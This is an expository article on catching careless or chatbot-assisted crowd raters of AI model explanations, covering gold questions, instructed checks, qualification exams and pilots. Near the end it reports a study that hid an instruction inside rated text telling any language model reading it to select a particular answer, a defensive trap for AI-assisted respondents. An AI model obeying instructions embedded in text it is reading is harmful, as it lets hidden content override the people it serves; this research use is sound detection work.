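# Gold questions and attention checks in crowdsourced ratings of model explanations

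## Why the raters of model explanations have to be checked

A model explanation is a proposed reason for an AI model's output, or a proposed description of one of the model's inner parts. It can be a sentence, a few highlighted words, or a label for a neuron. Automatic scores for explanations are crude, and most measure overlap with explanations that people wrote. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to explain its own answers and argued that human judgement is the most reliable way to tell whether an explanation supports an answer.

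Researchers who want many such judgements usually buy them online from people they never meet. Some of these people click at random, misread the instructions, skip items or paste the task into a chatbot. The standard way to catch this is to mix test items in with the real ones and discard the work of people who fail them. A gold question looks like any other item, but the researchers already know its correct answer. An instructed check states which option to select, so it tests reading but not understanding. Papers often call both kinds attention checks.

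### A rating task from start to finish

In one task, Narang and colleagues had their model read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a person about to roll a bowling ball, and the second describes a person napping on the couch. The model labeled the pair a contradiction and gave the explanation that nobody can nap and get ready to bowl at the same time.

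Raters saw the two sentences, the label and the explanation, and had to decide whether the explanation supported the label. The first question on the form was "Does the given explanation explain the relationship between the two sentences?", with yes and no buttons. A second question asked whether the explanation simply restated one of the sentences. A careful rater would presumably answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

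Narang and colleagues collected ratings for 100 examples from each dataset, in batches of ten with a check in every batch. They discarded a batch if the rater failed the check or left anything blank, and had someone else rate it. Five people rated each example, and an explanation counted as correct if most of them approved it. By that measure, 90% of the model's explanations for sentence pairs were correct, compared with 78% of the human-written explanations that came with the dataset. The researchers called the check a "golden question" on the form, but their example, an item reading "Select Yes", is an instructed check.

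Explanations can also be highlights, which *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) defines as parts of the input (words, phrases or sentences) that explain a prediction. If a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and the model labels the review negative, those two words might be the highlight, and the rater has to say whether they support the label. Narang and colleagues showed raters one highlighted phrase at a time, so raters could reject a bad phrase but could not report that the model had missed a good one.

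When the explanation is of a neuron, a single unit in a network, the rater typically sees the images that activate it most strongly beside a short description such as "dog snouts", and judges whether the description fits. In a related design, the rater studies example images for a neuron and then picks which of two new images also activates it. This second task has a right answer, which researchers can find by running the network on both images.

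### Where the raters come from

Narang and colleagues hired their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon launched in 2005. It shut permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), but its rules still matter to readers of the many published ratings that came from it. Researchers posted work as HITs, or Human Intelligence Tasks, which Amazon's *FAQs* describe as self-contained tasks that a worker completed for a reward. A researcher could put one item in a HIT or ten. The researcher then had 30 days to reject the work or to approve it and pay at least one cent.

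Prolific, one of the main alternatives, is a closed pool. According to its own *Methodological Justification Pack*, the company invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass its entry checks, which include an identity document and a live video selfie. Roughly one applicant in fourteen gets in. Researchers must pay at least $8 or £6 an hour, and they too approve or reject each submission.

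Mechanical Turk and Prolific both keep a record of each worker's past work, and researchers have relied heavily on it. A typical Mechanical Turk study admitted only workers with an approval rate above about 95%. But this rate measures how much of a worker's submitted work was approved for payment, and work could be approved even if no one had reviewed it. Amazon approved work automatically if the researcher did nothing for 30 days, and Prolific does the same after 21 days, according to its *Submissions guide*. Mechanical Turk workers could also return an unfinished task without affecting their approval rate.

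Prolific's advice weakens the link further, though for decent reasons. It suggests that researchers consider paying participants who clearly made an effort but gave poor data, and leaving them out of the analysis. Its policy in *Why do you need checks in your study?* bars researchers from rejecting anyone for failing a comprehension check, which tests whether a participant understood the instructions. Someone who misunderstands every study can therefore keep a clean record. Prolific reports that researchers rejected only 0.5% of submissions in 2025 and credits its screening of participants before they join. The screening may well contribute, but rules this lenient would keep the figure low even without it.

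Well-rated workers still fail attention checks when tested directly, though failure rates vary widely. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) tested 564 workers who had Amazon's "Master" status, at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more, and who were paid over $22 an hour. Of these, 126 (22.3%) failed at least one check. That is a harsh measure, because 94 of them failed an item that required the answer "strongly agree" to two statements about their own effort, and a modest person might have chosen "agree". Only 31 workers (5.5%) failed the logic check, which included a statement about preferring to eat fruit rather than paper.

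Four years later, *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) reported much worse results. Kay gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Attentive people who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, and on Prolific 23 of the 27 pairs showed a clear negative correlation. Among 600 Mechanical Turk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and approval rates above 95%, 26 of the 27 pairs were positively correlated, so a 95% approval rate is not evidence of careful work. Common screening measures flagged 61% of these workers, against 47% in a sample with no entry requirements. Kay takes this as a sign that careless work regularly goes unrejected. The two studies differ in year, pay and entry requirements, so it is hard to say what accounts for the gap, and neither had people rate explanations.

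### Invalid respondents and the traces they leave

An invalid respondent is someone whose answers do not reflect a judgement of the items. One example is the random clicker, who gets about half of the yes/no gold questions wrong and whose answers are unrelated to anyone else's. Pure random clicking is probably less common than one might expect. Kay points out that people are bad at producing random answers, and that careless respondents often repeat one option ("straightlining") or cycle through two or three.

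In a yes/no task, the straightliner is usually the person who always answers "yes", but an unbroken run of "yes" is only limited evidence of straightlining. If 90% of the explanations are good, as the sentence-pair results suggested, an honest rater has about a one in three chance of finding nothing to reject in a batch of ten. Kay's survey also shows signs of the habit. It asked respondents whether they were a large language model, and 37% of the unfiltered Mechanical Turk sample answered "yes", though some of those may have been bots or people joking. Another 27% answered "English", apparently because they thought the question was about what language they spoke.

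That second group is closer to the careful person who has misunderstood the task. Such a rater takes a reasonable time and passes every instructed check, but makes a consistent error, such as judging whether the label is correct when the question is about the explanation. Only gold questions are likely to expose this, and the errors will cluster on one type of item. The researchers' own instructions can be at fault. On their movie-review form, Narang and colleagues told raters to select "yes" if a phrase was in line with the review, "say positive", but the review as a whole was negative. It is hard to know how a conscientious rater would have applied that instruction.

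Raters who skip questions leave blanks, which are at least easy to count. The blanks matter most when they cluster on long or difficult items, because the remaining ratings then cover an easier set of explanations than the researchers chose. Careful raters can also leave blanks by overlooking questions. The reading-comprehension form was so long that Narang and colleagues advised raters to use the browser's search function to find all the questions.

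Yes/no answers may show almost no sign that a respondent used a language model. Prolific distinguishes software that completes a whole study from a real participant who gets help from a tool such as ChatGPT. To detect such help, it looks for signs like copy-pasting and switching tabs on questions that ask for written answers.

### What "yes" to everything does to a score

These respondents damage a study in different ways. Random clicking pulls a yes/no score toward 50%, which makes good explanations look worse and bad ones look better. Someone who always answers "yes" can only push the score up. The published result then looks like approval of the explanations. The people who built the model were hoping for that result, so they have little reason to look for a problem.

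Suppose that 20% of the raters in a pool say yes to everything, and that every careful rater would reject a particular explanation. If five raters are drawn independently from the pool, the explanation still gets a majority about 6% of the time. If 40% of the pool says yes to everything, it gets a majority about 32% of the time, so majority voting helps much less as the share of these raters grows. Studies that report the average share of "yes" answers don't have even this protection, and worthless explanations would score an average of 20% and 40% in the two cases.

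Raters who always say yes also distort comparisons between models. Suppose careful raters would approve 50% of one model's explanations and 70% of another's. If 40% of the pool always says yes, the average scores become 70% and 82%, so both models look good and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12. These raters pass any check that reads "Select Yes". They also agree with one another, so high raw agreement between raters doesn't show that they rated carefully.

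### The missing answer key

A gold question needs a correct answer, and questions about an explanation's quality seldom have one. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against assuming that there is a single correct explanation. People can justify the same label by highlighting different words, and when several people wrote explanations for the same sentence pair, their wording overlapped little. Judgements of explanations also vary with a person's background and expectations.

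In one output that Narang and colleagues printed, the model answered "music store" when asked where one can obtain a bass fiddle, and explained that a bass fiddle is an instrument. Some raters will think this explanation supplies exactly the missing fact, and others will object that it never mentions shops. If researchers used "Is this a good explanation?" as a gold question with "yes" as the correct answer, they would fail careful raters for holding a defensible opinion.

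The same researchers came across items that would be much safer as checks. In a dataset of commonsense questions, the human-written explanation for why someone fills a printer with ink was "health complications". Anyone who is reading will reject that. But rejecting it doesn't show that a rater can judge the bass fiddle item, and most real items are more like that one.

The two kinds of check come from fields where this problem hardly arose. Gold questions became common around 2010 in crowdsourced search evaluation, where workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a query. The organisers mixed in pages they had already judged. Many pages are clearly on or off topic, though some are borderline. Instructed checks come from survey psychology, where questions about attitudes have no answer key. Daniel Oppenheimer, Tom Meyvis and Nicolas Davidenko introduced the "instructional manipulation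 check" in 2009 to find respondents who were not reading, and Prolific still uses their term.

### What raters can judge

Even a perfectly attentive rater can judge only part of what people want to know about an explanation. Researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. For highlights, Wiegreffe and Marasović describe plausibility as how well the highlight supports the predicted label according to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it represents the model's decision process. The rater in the bowling example sees two sentences, a label and an explanation, but not how the model chose the label. The model might have picked "contradiction" because the word "napping" often appeared with that label in its training data, and the explanation would read just as well.

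Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their own system could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires experiments on the model. If the explanation highlights words in the input, researchers can delete those words and see whether the prediction changes, or keep only those words and see whether it stays the same. Ordinary raters take no part in these experiments, so gold questions can't turn their ratings into a test of faithfulness.

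A rater of neuron descriptions judges only whether the words fit the pictures on the screen, even though the network's activity determines which images go with a neuron. If the neuron also responds to car wheels, but the researchers showed only the images that activate it most strongly, all of them of dogs, every careful rater will approve the description "dog snouts".

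## Testing raters before they start

Researchers can identify workers who misunderstand the task by requiring them to pass a qualification test before they start rating. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) recommends that the test cover the different kinds of question in the task and be impossible to pass without fully understanding the instructions. Workers could pass a vocabulary quiz, or an item that reads "Select Yes", without understanding the task's instructions.

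### Exams in the format of the real task

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations from GPT-3 with explanations written by crowd workers. Before starting, raters took an exam of three HITs in the same format as one of the main tasks. They first saw only the explanation and judged whether it was factual and grammatical. They then saw the question and answer it explained, and judged whether it added new information, whether that information helped justify the answer, and whether there was enough of it. The exam had up to 18 questions, because some appeared only after a "yes" to an earlier one.

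Seventeen people took the first round. The researchers read their answers and decided by hand whom to admit. They also scored each person against the researchers' own answers. Scores ran from 5 to 14 out of 18, with a median of 11. Admitting everyone at or above the median would have given almost the same result as the manual decisions, so the researchers made 11 the pass mark for later applicants.

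The pass mark was only 61%, but a much stricter one would have left no raters. The study was open only to workers with an approval rate above 98% and more than 5,000 approved HITs, yet nobody matched the researchers on more than 14 questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues admitted that some of the questions were ambiguous. The pass mark is also fragile because it was a median from 17 people, and a weaker first group would have lowered it. It is justified because someone read the answers, and a researcher who borrows the method should do the same with their own applicants.

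In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) did something similar on a larger scale. They needed ratings of 3,500 explanations on eight criteria. Their exam had six explanations with acceptable answers marked in advance, plus a dummy question with strict instructions to catch people who weren't reading. Of the 700 workers who took it, 201 matched the acceptable answers at least 59% of the time and went on to trial rounds. During these rounds, workers pointed out several unclear points in the guidelines, and the researchers fixed them and added a list of frequently asked questions. The researchers then hand-picked 28 people, or 4% of those who had started, but gave no rule for choosing them, so it would be hard for anyone else to repeat this step.

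In both studies, a worker could disagree with the researchers on about four in ten answers and still pass. That is lenient for an exam, as one would expect when the questions have no clearly correct answers.

### Exams on the underlying task

Some raters misunderstand the task the model was solving. Anyone who doesn't know what "contradiction" means for a pair of sentences can't judge an explanation of why two sentences contradict each other. For sentence pairs, Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore added a second exam with eight questions about the task itself, and raters had to answer at least seven correctly to pass.

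The exam could be this strict because most questions about the labels have right answers. If each question offered the usual three labels, a person guessing at random would pass about once in 390 attempts. But the exam tests only whether someone can label sentence pairs, which is a prerequisite for rating explanations. Someone who labels every pair correctly could still approve every explanation without reading it.

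### Solving the problem before seeing the explanation

Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) built a test of this kind into every item in *e-ViL*, their comparison of models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. Raters looked at the image and answered the question before judging the explanations. The researchers knew the correct answers, so the form could check each rater's answer in the browser, and they threw out the ratings of anyone who got it wrong.

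Using the method to evaluate one model on one dataset, with 300 examples and three raters for each, cost only $108 to $117. Only 34 of 3,600 explanations had no valid rating because all three raters had answered wrongly. Since the check comes with every item, it can also catch raters who start well and then stop looking at the pictures.

The "known" answer is sometimes debatable. When three of the researchers independently labeled 100 pairs of images and sentences from one of their datasets, all three agreed on only 54. Careful raters will sometimes have a rating discarded because they read a picture differently. Kayser and colleagues also used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so every rating that counted came from someone who had reached the same answer as the model and was probably easier to convince.

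Wiegreffe and colleagues handled disagreement in the opposite way. They had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported, so they told raters to pretend that the answer was correct. For multiple-choice questions, they also hid the other options. This keeps raters who disagree in the study but gives up the check on their own answers. Making raters answer first seems better when the correct answer is beyond dispute, but a poor choice for questions such as whether a woman in a photograph looks sad.

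### Practice items with feedback

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested GopherCite, a model that backs up its answers with quotations from web pages. Raters compared two answers at a time and decided whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. The rater's job is much the same as with an explanation, although a supporting quotation doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

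At the start of each experiment, raters worked through four handmade examples that should have been easy for anyone who had understood the instructions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and a justification. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right, and about 85% passed.

With feedback, a rater who misreads the instructions and gets the first example wrong can read the justification and still pass, whereas an exam would turn them away. But four items are a weak filter. If each item has two options, a person guessing gets at least three right 31% of the time. A researcher who copies this design on Prolific can't reject the people who fail, so they must budget to pay them too.

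### A small vetted pool or a large screened one

Menick and colleagues used a wider pool of raters, who took four practice items, and a group of "super raters", who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time. In the first round of selecting super raters, 100 people judged 20 comparisons each, and 24 qualified. Three more rounds brought the group to 113. The researchers collected three ratings per item from super raters and six from the wider pool, to allow for raters they would later discard.

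These numbers give a rough estimate of when vetting saves money. The first round used 2,000 comparisons, and each later item needed three fewer ratings. If three vetted ratings are as useful as six others, and each costs the same, the round pays for itself after about 670 items. Many studies of explanations have fewer items than that. Vetting also delays the work, because raters can't start on the real items until the researchers have graded the exam and run any trial rounds.

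With a small pool of raters, the result may reflect the tastes of a few people. The 28 raters in *ACORN* judged an average of 625 explanations each. Wiegreffe and colleagues happened to collect some reassuring evidence. Eleven people rated 1,250 explanations for sentence pairs, and then seven others, who had worked on none of the earlier tasks, rated the same ones. The three raters of each explanation all accepted it in 14.5% of cases in the first group and 13.7% in the second. But workers had to pass the exams to join the main tasks, so this doesn't show how untested workers would have rated the explanations.

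Vetting doesn't make raters agree, either. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 meaning that raters always agree and 0 meaning that they agree no more than they would by chance. In the GPT-3 study, alpha was between -0.14 and 0.17 for six of the seven sets of explanations when raters judged whether an explanation added new information, a kind of question the exam covered. The hand-picked raters in *ACORN* reached 0.44 on a similar question, but the hand-picking may not be the reason. The explanations they rated came from deliberately varied sources, including some very bad ones, and raters agree more easily when the differences are large. Brassard and colleagues concluded from experience that strict qualifications, a hand-picked pool and open communication improved their data, but they reported no comparison with an unvetted group.

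The wider pool is also useful when the ratings helped train the model. Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite on the judgements of super raters, then ran two of their evaluations with new people and made sure the groups didn't overlap. If they had asked the super raters again, a good score might have meant only that the model had learned what those 113 people liked.

Some studies can't use a small pool at all. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested whether showing people a quality score beside an explanation helps them decide when to believe a model's answer about an image they can't see. They compared 14 ways of presenting the information and wanted about 30 new participants for each, so a pool of 28 would not have filled even one condition. They relied on Prolific's filters instead:

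- residence in the United States
- English as the primary language
- an undergraduate degree or higher
- an approval rate of 98% or more
- between 1,000 and 10,000 previous submissions

These filters probably bring in people who can follow instructions, but none of them selects for blind and low-vision users, for whom the explanations were partly meant. One of the datasets consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, such as what is in a bottle. The person holding the bottle can feel its shape and may remember which shelf it came from, while a Prolific participant has only the text on the screen. He and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of participants may limit how far the results apply to other groups.

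Vetted raters suit questions that need trained judgement, such as whether an explanation supports a label. If the question is whether an explanation helps or misleads its users, the raters should resemble those users, and the pre-test should check only that they understand the task. A harder test would exclude the people a bad explanation is most likely to mislead. Even when a question needs expertise, choosing raters because they agree with the researchers introduces bias.

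### How well a test predicts later work

The direct evidence on testing raters beforehand comes from tasks other than rating explanations, and it is mixed. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, cites 2010 work in which Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock found that qualification tests screened out unprepared workers in chart-reading experiments. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took a test, and 145 of them passed and did some work. The researchers later blocked only one of these workers for repeatedly failing hidden gold questions. That is encouraging, but without an untested group we can't tell how many of the others would have done just as well.

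*Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016) reports a less favorable result for workers who looked for faults in software. Their test scores and later accuracy had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.13. Excluding ties, the worker with the higher test score was also more accurate in about 57% of pairs of workers, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The difficulty of the test may matter. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) gave Mechanical Turk workers either an easy or a difficult test, followed by an easy or a difficult task. Those who took the difficult test were more accurate on both tasks. Workers with Amazon's "Master" status did well on the easy task but did worse on the difficult one than workers who had passed a test.

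A sample of real work might predict a rater's accuracy better than a quiz. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), Hata, Krishna and colleagues studied Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy changed by about three percentage points between the start and the end. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%.

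This is weaker evidence for a short pre-test than it sounds. Each checking task contained 50 judgements, so "five tasks" meant 250 judgements. The workers also differed little. Their final accuracy on the checking task averaged 89%, with a spread of about four points, and predicting 89% for everyone would have been off by only about three points. The figures also exclude people who gave up before 100 tasks.

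A worker can now pass an exam honestly and then hand the rest of the job to a chatbot. This weakens Hata and colleagues' suggestion, reasonable in 2016, that researchers could use fewer gold questions once they had identified good workers. Incentives can also change after the exam. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid 75 cents for each HIT in their main exam, which also decided who got further work, and 25 cents for a HIT in the same format afterwards. They timed every HIT and monitored agreement between raters. When someone worked unreasonably fast or substantially lowered agreement, they removed that person's ratings and collected new ones.

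## Writing questions with a known answer

A rater can pass an exam and still stop reading halfway through the paid work, so researchers also put checks among the real items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for these checks. The answer must be certain, or a response marked wrong may only be a different opinion. The check must also have the same format as the real items, or raters will spot it and try hard only on the checks.

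Many checks don't look like the real task. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) gives the example of asking for the third word on the page. Workers can easily spot such a question, so they can get it right and still do the real task badly. Gold questions about explanations can easily match the format of the real task, but most explanations are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so researchers have to find or write some that are.

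### Clearly bad and clearly good explanations

The easiest way to get a bad explanation is to take one from another item. Hata and colleagues did this with image descriptions. In one of their checks, they paired "A very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress. A swapped explanation has the same tone and length as the real ones because it comes from the same source. Someone still has to read each one before using it, because some explanations also fit the new item. For example, "A person cannot do both things at once" fits almost any pair of contradictory sentences.

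An explanation that contradicts the input is harder to spot than an off-topic one, because it is about the right subject. If a review calls a film dull from start to finish, the explanation might be that the reviewer enjoyed every minute. A rater who only checks that the explanation mentions the film will accept it. The input should state the contradicted fact outright, so that raters don't have to infer it.

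Explanations that are clearly good take more work. They should state the right reason plainly and support a label that is beyond dispute. Many of the human-written explanations that come with datasets are poor. When Narang and colleagues had raters judge such explanations from four datasets, most raters approved 99% of those for movie reviews but only 51% for reading comprehension and 16% for commonsense questions. One commonsense item asked where flower arrangements look good, and the explanation for the answer "table" was "Table Components BootstrapVue", which appears to refer to a software library for building web pages. A researcher who used the commonsense explanations as "yes" items without reading them would fail careful raters most of the time, though the worst ones make good "no" items.

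When the explanation is a set of highlights, random highlighting is an unreliable way to make a bad one because it can pick sentences that support the label. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) showed raters two copies of a movie review, each with three sentences highlighted, and asked which set better supported the label. In one comparison, a model chose one set and the other was random. Raters preferred the model's sentences for 57% of the reviews, preferred the random ones for 16%, and called the two equal for 27%. The reviews averaged 32 sentences, and about eight sentences supported the label in the reviews that were annotated. At that rate, three random sentences would include at least one supporting sentence 59% of the time. It would be safer to highlight sentences that only list the cast.

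In *What the DAAM* (2022), raters saw an AI-generated picture with an area highlighted and scored how relevant a word from the prompt was to that area. They could also report that the picture was too poor or that the word was missing from it. Some items had a punctuation mark instead of a word, such as a period, which no part of a picture can show. The researchers removed workers who gave these a relevance score, and rejected fewer than 2% of tasks. These checks take almost no effort to make and look just like the real items. But a worker who reported every word as missing would have passed all of them, so the low rejection rate is only modest evidence of careful work.

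### Neuron descriptions

For descriptions of neurons, researchers can make gold questions from photographs whose contents they already know. In the task used by *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), workers select all the images that contain a named thing, such as a ground beetle. A gold version could mix clear photographs of ground beetles with photographs of trains and kitchens. The unrelated images should be very different from the target, because a photograph of another kind of beetle would test knowledge of insects. Workers could look up unfamiliar terms, but a gold question shouldn't depend on their doing so when they earned five cents for a task that took about 15 seconds.

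Other studies use a rating scale. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), workers saw the ten images that most strongly activated a neuron and rated four descriptions of them from 1 to 5. For a gold question, the researcher could show ten photographs of dogs and include the descriptions "dogs" and "trains". It makes sense to accept a 4 or 5 for "dogs" and a 1 or 2 for "trains", since careful people use scales differently. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* similarly suggests giving partial credit for near misses.

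That study of neurons used a different check, which needs no known answer. After rating the four descriptions, workers chose the best one, and the researchers checked that this choice was consistent with the ratings. The check works on every real item, but it catches random clicking better than it catches people who follow a pattern. A worker who gives all four descriptions a 3 can choose any of them without an obvious contradiction, and so can one who always rates the first description highest and then picks it.

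### One sentence pair worked through

Take the earlier pair of sentences about a person getting ready to bowl and a person napping on the couch, with the label "contradiction". Here are four explanations a researcher might consider for a gold question:

| Explanation | Correct answer | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone getting ready to bowl is awake, and someone who is napping is asleep. | Yes | Yes |
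| A wide range of programs is more than a single line of action. | No | Yes |
| The person is asleep in both sentences. | No | Yes |
| The person is bowling, not napping. | Disputed | No |

The explanation about being awake and asleep gives a reason why the two sentences conflict and takes no special knowledge to follow. The one about programs comes from another item on Narang and colleagues' rating form, where it explained a contradiction between two sentences about an organisation's work. It made sense there, but a rater who glances at the sentences here will notice that it has nothing to do with bowling. "The person is asleep in both sentences" takes a little more care to judge, because it mentions sleep and sounds like an explanation.

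Careful raters would disagree about the explanation "The person is bowling, not napping". Some would accept it because it names the two conflicting activities. Others would object that it only repeats the two sentences with a "not" between them, without explaining why one person can't do both. A very literal rater might add that the person hasn't started bowling yet.

Suppose half of all careful raters would accept an explanation, and the researcher marks "yes" as the correct answer. Half the careful raters then fail, the same rate as people clicking at random, so the item can't be used to distinguish the two groups. Someone who approves everything always passes. Excluding everyone who fails would remove strict raters and keep lenient ones, which would raise the scores of the explanations being studied. The explanation could still be used as an ordinary rating item, where the disagreement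 is part of what the study is meant to measure.

A strict rater might say that even the clear "yes" explanation nearly restates the sentences. The form asked about restating separately, so it would be best to count only the answer to the main question.

### Why both answers are needed

If every gold question has the same correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", people who always give that answer will pass. Researchers therefore need gold questions of both kinds, and the simplest arrangement is to include one of each in every batch.

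The pattern of mistakes can also show what went wrong. Raters who judge the label instead of the explanation will say "yes" to all the usable explanations in the table, because "contradiction" is the right label for that pair. They will pass the "yes" item and fail the "no" items. Clicking "yes" without reading produces the same pattern, so the researcher may have to check response times or ask raters what they thought the question meant. If many raters are judging the label, the instructions are probably unclear.

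Gold questions also shouldn't stand out from the real items. If nearly all the real explanations are good, a gold explanation about a completely different subject will be conspicuous, while one that contradicts the input will be less so.

### Piloting the items

The person who wrote a question knows the intended answer, so they can easily miss other ways to read it. *Examples of Good (and Bad) Attention Check Questions in Surveys*, by Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, reports that some attentive people agreed with the seemingly foolproof check "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" because they were paid every two weeks. Others agreed that they enjoyed "parabanjology", a made-up word, because it sounded interesting and they didn't want to rule it out. Researchers learned this by asking people to explain their answers, which is worth doing in any pilot.

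People who pass one kind of check can fail another. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) compared online participants with people in a lab as they judged videos of animated characters. Of the 72 participants, 69 passed every check that gave an instruction in the video or audio, but 32 failed at least one "same video" check, in which the two videos they were comparing were identical. The online and lab groups did not differ significantly on these checks. Many participants probably expected a difference and thought they saw one, since it is unlikely that nearly half of them, including people in a lab, had stopped paying attention. A pilot would have revealed this problem before the main study.

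For a basic pilot, the researcher can give the items to about 20 people who have reason to be careful, such as colleagues who haven't seen the answers, and drop or rewrite any item that more than one of them gets wrong. Even if all 20 get an item right, the true failure rate among careful people could be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit, so researchers should keep monitoring the items during the study. In *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (2020), where people compared stories written by models, the researchers reviewed by hand every check that fewer than 80% of respondents passed and concluded that none was too difficult.

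A pilot can also show that an item is too easy to be useful, but only if some participants are careless, so a trial with colleagues won't reveal this. A small paid trial on the platform might, if the researcher can use another sign of care, such as written comments, to compare the people who pass with those who fail.

### Small sets wear out

Real items rarely appear twice for the same worker, so a repeated item is probably a check. Workers also talk on forums, where they can share the answers. Once they recognise the gold questions, they can answer those correctly and click through the rest. Passing is then only weak evidence that a worker rated the other items carefully, though failing is still informative.

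When the pool of raters is small, each rater soon sees the same gold questions again. With one gold question for every ten explanations, the hand-picked raters in *ACORN* would have answered an average of about 62 gold questions each, so they would have seen every question in a set of ten about six times.

Hata and colleagues made 11,290 different checks so that workers couldn't memorise them, and put three among the 58 questions in each task. The 1,134 workers answered checks 34,998 times, so each check appeared about three times on average. The researchers marked the checks as correct or incorrect by hand, since workers might otherwise have failed for reading a description differently.

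Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, and they cite earlier work on how workers can exploit a small set. Items whose correct answer is "no" are easy to make by swapping explanations between sentence pairs. A hundred sentence pairs with one explanation each give 9,900 mismatched combinations, though some will fit by accident and a worker may notice the same sentences coming back. The "yes" items take more work because someone has to write or verify each one. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* notes that gold answers can be expensive because they require experts, but for explanations of everyday sentence pairs, a careful non-expert is probably enough.

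### Instructed checks

Instructed checks avoid most of this work because the researcher decides the answer and doesn't need to find an explanation that everyone would judge the same way. They are also useful when the real question is a matter of taste and no gold question is possible.

Questions with a known answer still need careful wording. In *A large, crowdsourced evaluation of gesture generation systems on common data* (2021), participants used sliders to rate the gestures of an animated figure. Some attention checks showed a message over the video with the rating to give, and others replaced the normal audio with a synthetic voice reading the message aloud. The researchers accepted any rating within three points of the requested number because sliders are hard to set exactly. They also avoided the numbers from 13 to 19 and the multiples of ten from 30 to 90, because pairs like "thirteen"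 and "thirty" sound alike and an attentive participant could have misheard the number and failed.

Rosenzweig and colleagues advise against checks that tell people to ignore a straightforward question and choose an unrelated answer. Such checks go against normal behaviour and remove good respondents who read with ordinary care. A plain "Please select strongly agree to show you are paying attention" is better. The researchers also recommend checks that others have already tested. Their employer, CloudResearch, sells data-quality tools, including attention checks, but the advice seems sound.

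A hidden instruction should also be in text that raters have to read. Narang and colleagues told raters on their reading-comprehension form not to read the whole passage, so raters who complied could have missed an instruction in the middle of it and failed the check. The explanation, which they did have to read, would have been a fair place for one. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), a study of how people interpret highlighted words, placed three hidden checks at random in the last two thirds of the task, which makes sense if people start carefully and then speed up. Twelve of 76 workers failed in the main experiment, and all 36 passed in a second one.

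Some researchers leave out such checks. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) asked people to read a short story and judge one statement about it as true or false. It used no attention check, citing evidence that people sometimes fail checks on purpose because they find them controlling, and that checks lead to too few young and less educated respondents. This was reasonable for a study with 29,259 responses, one per person. It would be harder to defend if a few dozen people each rated hundreds of explanations, because one careless rater could affect a large share of the data. The objection about control also seems weaker for gold questions, which look like ordinary work.

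### Questions about what the text said

Questions can also ask about the content of the text the person has just read. These show more than an instructed check does, because the answer depends on the text's meaning. In *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring*, the researchers first tried asking whether a keyword was in the title, but this did not work. People can answer such a question by scanning for the word. Simple true-or-false statements they wrote by hand, such as "The protagonist is a child", were very effective at filtering out poor responses. About 15% of responses failed the checks, and the researchers collected replacements.

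Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, combined content questions with an instructed check. A language model had judged political statements as true or false and explained its verdicts. The 467 respondents each read four of these explanations and rated how assertive the language was from 0 to 10. The researchers warned them to expect attention checks.

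The researchers put the instructed check partway through one of the explanations. There, they told respondents to ignore the question and select 6 to show that they had read that far. They also told any language model reading the text to choose 1. The content checks were multiple-choice questions asked immediately after a rating, when respondents could no longer reread the explanation. The researchers removed everyone who failed the instructed check, which they considered easy, and everyone who scored below four out of five on the content questions.

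Placing the instruction in the explanation was a good idea because respondents had to read the text they were rating to find it. But the instruction told them to ignore the question, which Rosenzweig and colleagues advise against. A respondent might have mistaken the instruction for part of the model's output and rated its tone along with the rest. The wording "Please select 6 for this explanation" would have reduced that risk.

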